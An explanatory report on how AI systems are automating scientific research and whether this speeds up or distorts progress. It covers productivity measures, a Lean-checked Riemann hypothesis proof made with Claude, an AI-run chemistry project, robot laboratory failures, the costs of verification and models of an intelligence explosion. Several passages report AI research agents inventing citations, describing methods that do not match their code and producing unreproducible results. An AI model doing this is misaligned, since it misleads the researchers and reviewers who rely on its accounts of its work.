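# AI automation of science and technology: does it speed up progress or distort it?

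## What automating research means and how progress is measured

Research automation is the use of AI systems for scientific or engineering tasks that people used to do. It can cover a single step, such as searching the literature, or a whole project from idea to result. How much will it speed up technological progress? And will the faster progress happen in areas where it benefits people, or in areas that already attract research because they offer money, prestige and plentiful data? A laboratory can work twice as fast on a problem that nobody needs solved, so an answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, though people often treat it as if it does.

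The US Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a programme that joins up supercomputers, laboratories and AI systems, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. It is not obvious how to measure that doubling. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the measures of success Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, gave to Congress included computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the AI models, and adoption by scientists, none of which is a research result. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress urges the department to commit to outcomes instead, such as specific reductions in the cost of electricity or nuclear cleanup.

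### Tasks, projects and fields

A project to find a cancer drug starts when somebody chooses the cancer and decides that it is worth the money. Somebody forms a hypothesis, say that blocking a certain protein will slow the tumour, then designs an experiment that could prove it wrong, runs it and analyses the data. Other people check the result by reviewing or repeating the work. If it holds up, regulators, manufacturers and doctors still have to adopt the drug, which can take longer than all the earlier steps.

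AI can take over one of these tasks while people do the rest. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, but people chose that problem, selected the training data and decided what counted as success. For that reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) does not count such a predictor as a scientist, however valuable its predictions.

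Automating a research project means having a machine repeatedly test hypotheses and use the results to revise them. King's robot Adam did this for yeast genetics in the 2000s, though its builders chose the organism. Adam stored rival hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

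King grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much people still intervene. A level 1 system does one bounded task. A level 3 system runs a closed loop of experiments within a question that people have set. A level 4 system pursues a research programme and sets its own subsidiary questions, and a level 5 system also identifies which problems matter. King points out that the grade measures only autonomy, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

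Automating a whole field involves more than even level 5 of King's scale, which ends once the knowledge exists. A field also has to divide money among projects, sort good results from bad and get the good ones used. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) treats funding, peer review and uptake as stages of research alongside the work itself.

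How often scientists use AI is a poor measure of how far research is automated. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, grades them by how far AI organises, executes and validates the workflow, not by how often it is used. A laboratory where everybody consults a chatbot all day may have automated only single tasks. The degree of automation also varies within a project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and search, rates its developers' own workflow on a separate five-level scale, with experimentation and deployment at level 4 but the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2. These ratings are the contributors' own impressions, so the gap between them is probably more informative than either number.

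Automation can also add tasks. The OECD's *AI and scientific productivity* cites a study of synthetic biology in which robots took over repetitive work such as pipetting. Researchers then had to prepare and supervise the robots, and to check and standardise the large volumes of resulting data. Counting the tasks handed to machines will therefore overstate the labour saved.

AI may also be able to automate research without being used to do so. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research and development automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. Companies might still employ people because new methods spread slowly or regulation gets in the way. By this definition, a system that matches a good chemist at ten times the chemist's salary does not make the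 job automatable, but cheaper computing could, even if the system doesn't improve. Conversely, a firm may give work to an AI because it answers overnight, even if it does the work worse than the staff did. The share of research that AI does is therefore weak evidence of whether it matches human researchers, and vice versa.

### Three kinds of measure

The broadest measure of progress is total factor productivity, the growth in an economy's output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. It covers every technology, including kinds that did not exist ten years earlier, but it also covers much that has nothing to do with technology. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the evidence, cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who traced part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less. An AI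 system that doubled the pace of chemistry might not show up in this measure for years.

Measures specific to a field are closer to the research. Chip makers can measure transistor density, plant breeders can count bushels per acre, and medical researchers can estimate years of life saved. But each measure captures only part of a field's progress. Transistor density leaves out energy efficiency, now the focus of much chip research. Crop yields depend on farmers as well as breeders. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the hypothetical example of a stream of better seeds that farmers never buy, so yields stagnate even though the research succeeded. A measure of one technology can also level off because inventors have moved on to another. Years of life saved is less prone to this problem because it applies to both antibiotics and gene therapy, but it would also rise if fewer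 people smoked.

Counts of papers and patents are another measure, and they are easy to collect. Clancy reports that papers per author held steady through the twentieth century and have risen slightly since. That would indicate steady progress only if a paper from 2000 contributed as much as a paper from 1950. Patents must pass a test of novelty, but firms also file them to keep rivals out. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025), in *Patents to Products*, found that the link between patents and new products weakens as firms get larger, and that market leaders' patents are associated with stronger deterrence of competitors' innovations.

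### Falling research productivity

The best-known claim built on such measures comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Their definition is a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so it includes spending on equipment. The leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to Asterisk, transistor density grew about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by roughly 7% a year. The pattern is similar for major American crops, whose yields grew about 1.5% a year between 1969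 and 2009 while research effort grew by a factor of six to 24, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

People mostly dispute what the figures mean, not the figures themselves, starting with the use of percentages. Clancy gives a simplified example from corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That increase is 1.5% of a 100-bushel yield but only 1% of a 150-bushel yield. By the ratio above, research productivity fell by a third, even though the same amount of research added the same amount of corn every year. Percentages are the natural choice for studying economic growth, because growth models tie steady percentage growth in income to steady percentage growth in technology. They are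 a less natural choice for judging whether discoveries have become harder to make.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question a different step in the argument of Bloom and colleagues, who infer the supply of ideas from growth by assuming that ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. Fort and colleagues matched patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, then examined separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per research dollar rose, as did the elasticity of patents to research spending: a firm that spent 1% more obtained about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016. Patents predicted a firm's productivity growth at least as well in later years as in earlier ones. The decline was in the part of growth that patents did not explain,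 and Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets now do less to reward inventive firms.

This is a serious challenge, but it has two weaknesses. Among publicly traded firms alone, the raw number of patents per unit of research still falls, though quality-adjusted counts do not. Fort and colleagues also concede that patents cover only some of the ideas in an economy, so unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and be getting scarcer.

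*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, raises a more basic objection. Rising effort with flat growth shows that ideas are getting harder to find only if extra effort, other things equal, yields extra ideas. The survey finds no support for that assumption in Bloom and colleagues' paper or data, though there may be good reasons elsewhere to believe it.

Citations offer another way to measure progress. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of whether disruptiveness is declining, and the large majority report that it is. This tally is less independent than it looks, because three of the five authors made the best-known version of the claim in 2023, and the team found the studies mainly by following citations to that paper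 and three others. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes critics' argument that part of the decline is an artefact, because average scores fall simply because scientists publish more and there is more to cite. This objection doesn't apply to studies that find a decline without using citations, such as those of patent texts and car models. But one study on the list found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020 while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed level.

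In most cases studied, keeping a technology improving at a constant percentage rate has taken more and more effort. Nobody has established whether this is because discoveries have become harder to make or because research institutions work less well. Policy documents tend to leave out this uncertainty. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) states without qualification that scientific productivity has slowed. But in a European Commission survey cited in the OECD essay, only 15% of experts thought research productivity had fallen over the previous decade, and more than half thought it had risen.

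### Distortion

Distortion is a gap between the direction research takes and the direction that would do the most good by some standard. Calling research distorted without naming that standard only expresses disapproval. People who worry about AI in science have at least three standards in mind.

Some worry that AI will lead scientists to study fewer topics. Testing this requires comparing the spread of research topics with what it would have been without AI. Software can estimate the spread from the texts of papers or patents. However, *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, an analysis of over 11 million American patents, found that different representations of the same text can yield opposite conclusions about whether inventions are converging.

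Others worry that research effort will shift away from the work most valuable to society. Castellacci and colleagues describe this as a divergence between private and social returns, in which a scientist gets the credit for an extra paper while everyone who reads the literature has to sort through more clutter. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. The benchmark here is the division of effort that would do the most good, counting all harms and benefits, and no one can observe it directly.

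A separate fear is that dangerous inventions will arrive before the ones that protect against them. For example, a method for building a virus and a vaccine against that virus might both be certain to appear within the same decade. The topics studied and the total effort could be the same whichever came first.

A change can be bad by one of these standards and good by another. If half the world's virologists drop their projects to study a new epidemic, research covers fewer topics but its social value goes up.

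### A case that strains the definitions

Suppose an AI tool triples the number of papers a branch of cancer research publishes with the same staff, but the number of years of life the field saves each year stays the same. A tripling is plausible, since Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and others in which researchers who used AI in their work published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. Part of that gap may reflect existing differences between researchers who adopt AI and those who don't.

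Whether research has sped up depends on how productivity is measured. Measured in papers per scientist, it has tripled. It has fallen by two-thirds by the method that Bloom and colleagues applied to medicine, which counts articles or clinical trials as research effort and years of life saved as the result. The results differ because the first method treats papers as an output of research and the second treats them as an input.

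Measuring outcomes, such as lives saved, seems to be the better test, but a flat trend can be misleading. A drug idea published this year cannot save anyone until it has been through trials, so two flat years would be unsurprising even if the tool were excellent, though twenty would be hard to explain this way. The trend also has to be compared with what would have happened without the tool. If research productivity fell by 7% a year, as estimated for chips, a field with a fixed staff would lose half its rate of progress in about ten years. A tool that kept the rate level for that decade would have left it twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but the chart would show only a flat line.

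The tripling does not show whether the field is distorted. If the new papers concentrate on the cancers with the best data, topics have narrowed. If reviewers spend their time on papers that help no patient, effort has moved away from social value, even if topics are as varied as ever. Neither fact would show whether dangerous inventions will come before protective ones. Judging that requires knowing what else the tool makes easier to design, and how soon.

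## What AI systems can do in research at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, AI systems had carried out most of a research project at least once in each of mathematics, chemistry and machine learning. People still intervened, at different points in each field, and some results deserve more trust than others.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies, roughly, that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as possible along the number line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician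 just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack. He started in early October from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method relies on a step from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this step with a chain of transformations known as theta lifts, and Claude worked out that the chain needed √X links for a sum of length X. In his note on the work, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

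Mathematicians would normally have little patience with a proof that its author could not explain, but they accepted this one within a day because Lean had checked it, so they did not have to trust Alpöge or Claude. Lean checks proofs with a small piece of code, the kernel, which uses basic logical axioms to make sure that an argument has no gaps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is conventional software rather than another AI, and that programmers have rewritten it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

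The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formalised mathematics, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, and worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, logged his own checks. One checker checked the entire proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

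A person still had to check that the claim at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can confirm only that the argument establishes that claim. Hindustan Times expected this review to take weeks, but it went faster, probably because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Sutherland could therefore confirm that the statement being proved used that definition and that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

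Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a broader version of the hypothesis. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo's former supervisor had already spent months reading it. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft, and those problems remain open. Comparing the two attempts is unfair to Masullo, who had planned another year of work and whose draft still has a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems. But checking the 17 million lines took a day, while checking the 940 pages had already taken months, which shows that the difficulty of checking a result depends less on its subject, or even its length, than on its form.

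The machines checked only that the theorem is true. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Anthropic staff and Claude have since shortened it to about 76,000 lines. An ordinary 12-core computer can build this version in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server. *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that no mathematician has read the short version through. There is a similar backlog across mathematics. AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes thousands of pages of machine-generated proofs that people have yet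 to go through.

### A new reaction in a month

Chemistry has no equivalent of Lean, so a person or a robot has to mix the compounds and observe the result. In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one, a company that builds AI and robotics for drug research, tested how much of that work a machine could do. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's chemistry platform, Maria, and a robot laboratory the company had designed for AI to use. IT之家 reported on the project.

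The work began on October 2 with a loose brief, like one a supervisor might give a graduate student. The system was to look for valuable new reagents that would make new reactions possible, and everything had to happen in a single container to keep costs down. Within three days it had a detailed plan to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and so join two common building blocks of drugs by a carbon-carbon bond. Chemists very much want to be able to make this kind of precise change to a molecule's core, which they call skeletal editing.

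On October 12 Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds. Chemists then adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria's analysis was ready six days after that. The round mostly failed. It produced some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen atom did not move.

Chemists found out why by testing the products themselves. Two ingredients that appeared in nearly all of the 384 experiments were reacting with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without that pair had worked. The chemists ran experiments to confirm this, then handed the project back to the AI, which planned a new round that replaced the troublesome ingredient and changed other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a last round the robots ran seven single-container reactions, and six gave the right product. By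 November 1 the team had shown that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting compounds, and it published a preprint.

The AI chose the reaction, designed the experiments and did much of the analysis, while people set the brief, corrected the plan, diagnosed the failure and confirmed the one success. This is roughly level 3 on King's scale of autonomy, with people still in the loop, although choosing the reaction goes a little beyond that. It is hard to say how much time the system saved, because no team of chemists attempted the same project without it. The researchers also found that the AI misread some of the papers it cited. They think that more computing power would fix some of the faults but that the agents themselves still need work.

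An earlier project by Molecule.one and OpenAI, from June 2026, had a similar division of labour. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to a copper-based reaction that medicinal chemists use but struggle to run reliably. Maria ran 10,080 small reactions over two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. People wrote the prompts, made minor corrections to the procedures and approved the experiments. They also repeated some reactions by hand at normal laboratory scale. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, yields were higher at that scale for 11 of the 14 pairs of compounds. The manual work therefore showed that the robots' small reactions were an imperfect guide to what a chemist would get at the bench, and that they tended to underestimate it.

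### How robot laboratories fail

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials around the clock. Its robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026) writes in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

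It also stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots can't always reset it. An alert then wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. In the early days the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, says such problems arise because ordinary laboratories are set up for human workers in ways that nobody notices until a robot arrives, and automating one step only moves the bottleneck to the next. His company designed the robots and the AI together for that reason.

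A more serious failure involved the A-Lab's results. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had run by itself for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted (Chemistry World, *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*). Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper now carries a correction. IT之家 gives the tally as 36 out of 57, which presumably reflects the correction. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) blames people who treated the output of an automated pipeline as a discovery without independent verification. A jammed rack stops the line, but if the software misreads an X-ray scan, the laboratory keeps running with the error in its results and may use it to choose the next experiments.

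### A machine-written paper

Machine learning looks like the easiest science to automate from end to end, because its experiments are computer programs. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners introduced in 2024, was an early attempt. It proposes ideas, compares them with the literature, writes and runs the code for experiments, plots the results and writes a paper. A language model then reviews the paper.

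In 2025 the team submitted three papers from a second version of the system to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as planned, before publication.

People often cite this as the first machine-written paper to pass peer review, but the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, the probability that at least one of three ordinary submissions gets in is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The expected number of acceptances is about two, so one is slightly low, though three papers are far too few to show that the system did worse than usual. The team had also picked the three from a larger batch. The result shows that the system could produce a paper that looked like an ordinary workshop paper to reviewers,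 who do not usually rerun the experiments.

The AI Scientist ran on models much weaker than those of late 2026, so its paper is a poor guide to what is possible now. thezvi quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who recently called Google's newest Gemini models unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis of it, and said that they suggested follow-up work she had not thought of. That is one user's impression, and tests of reliability have given worse results. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites reproducibility benchmarks on which AI agents perform near or below chance, and *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) cites a study that found invented citations, method descriptions that did not match the code, and unreproducible results across all the baseline agents.

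### The cost of verification

The simplest explanation for this unevenness is that some results are much easier to check than others. It takes money, skilled labour and waiting time to verify a result to the standard that others in the field require before they build on it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

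A little arithmetic shows why the cost matters so much once AI can generate ideas cheaply. Suppose that one candidate result costs *g* to generate and *v* to check, that a fraction *p* of candidates are correct, and that the check never errs. The average cost of one confirmed result is then

(*g* + *v*) ÷ *p*

As AI reduces *g* towards zero, the cost approaches *v* ÷ *p*, and reducing *g* further hardly helps. If *v* is also close to zero, *p* can be very small, because a computer can generate and discard a million bad candidates. If every check takes a week in a laboratory, *p* has to be high, and raising it takes judgement about what is worth trying. In the Google and Molecule.one project, only one of 384 experiments succeeded. After chemists found the incompatible ingredients, 37 of 96 succeeded, or more than one in three.

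Checks do err, though, and a cheap check that lets wrong results through may be worse than a slow one. If it passes a fraction *f* of the incorrect candidates and all of the correct ones, the share of passing results that are correct is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If one in a hundred candidate results is correct and a check wrongly passes 5% of the others, only about 17% of the results that pass are correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks checks by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and whether an AI could pass without justifying the claim. Formal proof checkers rank highest, and language models judging their own work rank lowest.

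The three cases fit this account fairly well. For the Riemann proof, *v* was about a day of computing and expert attention, which is very little for a result of that size, and *f* was practically zero, so it did not matter that the proof came from a system nobody fully trusts. In the chemistry project, each round took days, and the tests showed whether a reaction had worked but not why it had failed, so chemists had to step in. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Drugs also have to go through clinical trials.

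Machine learning falls between the two. A computer can easily run the code and report a score, but an expert has to judge whether the score supports the paper's claim and whether the claim is worth pursuing. The AI Scientist automated the whole sequence but had a sound check for only part of it, so its middling papers are about what one would expect.

AI can help with the checking too, as Masullo's draft showed within hours. But finding a fault is easier than establishing that there are none, and *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) concludes that automated systems still miss many serious errors. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes using Lean in other sciences. An AI would list every assumption missing from a researcher's instructions, the researcher would approve or reject each one, and Lean would check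 the reasoning built on them. This could catch many errors, since many fields leave their rules about units, sampling and statistical thresholds unwritten. It would have caught the two incompatible ingredients only if somebody had already thought to doubt them.

### Where the explanation fails

Some tasks still need people even though the results are easy to check. Anyone watching the A-Lab's cameras can see at once whether a jammed rack is free again, but the robots often can't free it. They lack dexterity and the ability to cope with a mess, and better verification would not give them either.

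The Riemann hypothesis suggests that easy checking isn't enough if the model can't find the answer. Lean could have checked a proof years before anyone had one, yet as recently as October the mathematician Terence Tao thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and might remain unsolved until 2050. Easy checking may still have helped indirectly, because developers can train a model on millions of attempts wherever a computer can score them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", which he says includes AI research.

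Invented citations are a stranger exception, because looking up a reference is about the easiest check in science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports that fabricated citations have turned up in papers accepted at leading venues. Nobody looked these up. Easy checks protect a field only if somebody has a reason to run them, and a reviewer with a pile of submissions may not.

The largest exception concerns where people use AI. *Autonomous Research Agents* finds that the fields with the soundest checks have the smallest share of the work on research agents, and that most of the work is in areas where the check depends on interpretation or doesn't exist. If ease of checking determined how much research AI does, agents would cluster in mathematics. Ease of checking therefore explains fairly well where automated research is reliable, but it doesn't explain well where people attempt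 it. An AI system can write a plausible paper for about the same price whether or not the field has sound checks.

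## The argument that automated research makes progress explode

If AI does a growing share of research, technology should advance faster, but how much faster is disputed. Some writers expect an explosion, meaning a century of progress in a decade, or progress that keeps speeding up until it hits some physical limit. Their argument has five premises:

1. New technology comes from research effort.
2. The supply of capable minds limits research effort.
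3. AI can replace those minds.
4. People can copy and improve AI minds much faster than they can raise and train scientists.
5. The gains in technology feed back into more research effort.

Premises 1 to 4 would give a large burst of progress. Premise 5 is needed for progress that accelerates by itself.

### From Good to PASTA

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this assumes the process can be repeated, with each machine designing the next.

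Repeated improvement isn't enough for an explosion, though. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is more than about 21% better than the first. Good gave no reason to expect the improvements to stay large.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, first circulated in 2017) models research as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. If every task is essential and machines take over a fixed share of them, technology gets a one-off boost and growth later returns to its old rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is permanently faster but steady. If they take over all the tasks, growth can explode.

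Aghion and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "explode". In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at any moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The prediction is that growth will follow such a curve for a while, until something the model leaves out takes over.

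The argument depends on a kind of AI that Holden Karnofsky named PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series on his blog Cold Takes. PASTA is any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It would not have to resemble a person in other ways. Progress would explode because these systems could be copied, and more minds would have more ideas, including ideas for making more minds. Karnofsky put the chance of AI this transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

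He also argued that current growth cannot be normal, because at this rate the economy would outgrow the atoms in the galaxy within 10,000 years. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up or collapse at some point. This is a good reason not to assume growth will stay at 2% forever, but it is weak evidence that growth will speed up next.

### The idea production function

Whether the loop takes off or fizzles out depends on the idea production function, a formula for how fast research produces new technology:

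rate of new ideas = L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is research effort, with AI work counted as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. A is the level of technology. The full version also has a constant for each researcher's productivity, which only sets the scale.

λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of new ideas. Economists usually put it lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's work, a problem they call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort yields only about 68% more ideas.

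β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, which economists call fishing out. Dividing the formula by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, L^λ ÷ A^β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of technology therefore makes it eight times as hard to keep up the same percentage growth. In Clancy's corn example, where the same research added the same number of bushels every year, β is 1. Bloom and colleagues estimated it at 3.1 for the economy as a whole, assuming that λ is 1.

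Suppose that AI raises research effort tenfold, once, and that λ = 1 and β = 3. Growth is ten times as fast at first, then falls back to its old rate as the easier ideas run out. Technology ends up at about 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) the level it would otherwise have reached. If effort was already growing by 4% a year, the first decade would bring about 45 years of ordinary progress, and the lead over the old path would eventually level off at a little under 60 years.

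Progress can explode only if better technology keeps raising research effort. Suppose effort L is proportional to A^φ, where A is the level of technology, so that a 1% improvement in technology raises effort by φ%. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λφ−β), which rises with A only if λφ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, φ has to be above 3.

- If φ is 1, the growth rate falls to a quarter each time technology doubles.
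- If φ is 3, growth is steady.
- If φ is 4, the growth rate doubles each time technology doubles. If the first doubling took ten years, the second would take five and the third two and a half, and the model would reach infinity after 20 years.

A φ above 3 sounds implausible, since it means that 1% better technology leads to over 3% more research. But it could happen if machines built more machines. In one case that Aghion and colleagues work out, machines and people produce goods together, and some of the output pays for more machines. If machines do all the research as well, their formula implies that φ is 1 divided by the share of production that people still do. When people do all of it, φ is 1. When they do half, φ is 2. It passes 3 only when people do less than a third. (Jones's corrected copy of the chapter admits a mistake in the original proof of this case, credits Philip Trammell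 with a correct one, and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

So if β is about 3, automating research alone would not make technology in general explode. Machines would also have to take over much of the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar view in their review of the economics of AI that can do essentially all work. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it on its own.

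The threshold may be lower in AI research. There A can stand for the efficiency of AI software, and doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This makes φ equal to 1, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β for software, which has to be measured. Explosive progress in one field could also spill over into others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields whose advances speed up one another and an economy that funds more research as it grows. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, so the six-year estimate is only as reliable as those trends.

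### A century of biology in a decade

The two best-known forecasts predict roughly the same speed of progress, but for different reasons. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, starts from how biology has advanced. Amodei asks what would happen after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines, there and again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

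Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. That would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

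Amodei's evidence is that major discoveries seem to depend on talent. The same people often make several of them, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that AI could achieve a hundredfold speed-up, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time and need several attempts.

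The arithmetic also assumes that major discoveries drive nearly all progress in biology. If they drive only half of it and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 5.5. Amodei says that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from those discoveries. That seems plausible for laboratory methods but is harder to accept for clinical trials. He argues, though, that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect gets through much faster. The mRNA vaccines for COVID, for example, took nine months to approve.

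### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader forecast based on growth rates instead of case histories. They think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems can collectively match human researchers. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the same compression beginning in 1925. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929, and Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis.

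They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply several trends from early 2025. The computing power used to train leading models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these trends made training more than ten times as effective each year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Multiplying these last two trends gives a 25-fold annual increase in the number of AI researchers of a given ability.

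Their claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human effort comes from dividing an annual increase of 2,400% by one of 4%. Comparing percentages exaggerates the gap when one of them is so large. Doubling rates are a better comparison for quantities that compound. AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort about once in 18 years, a ratio of about 80, which is still very large.

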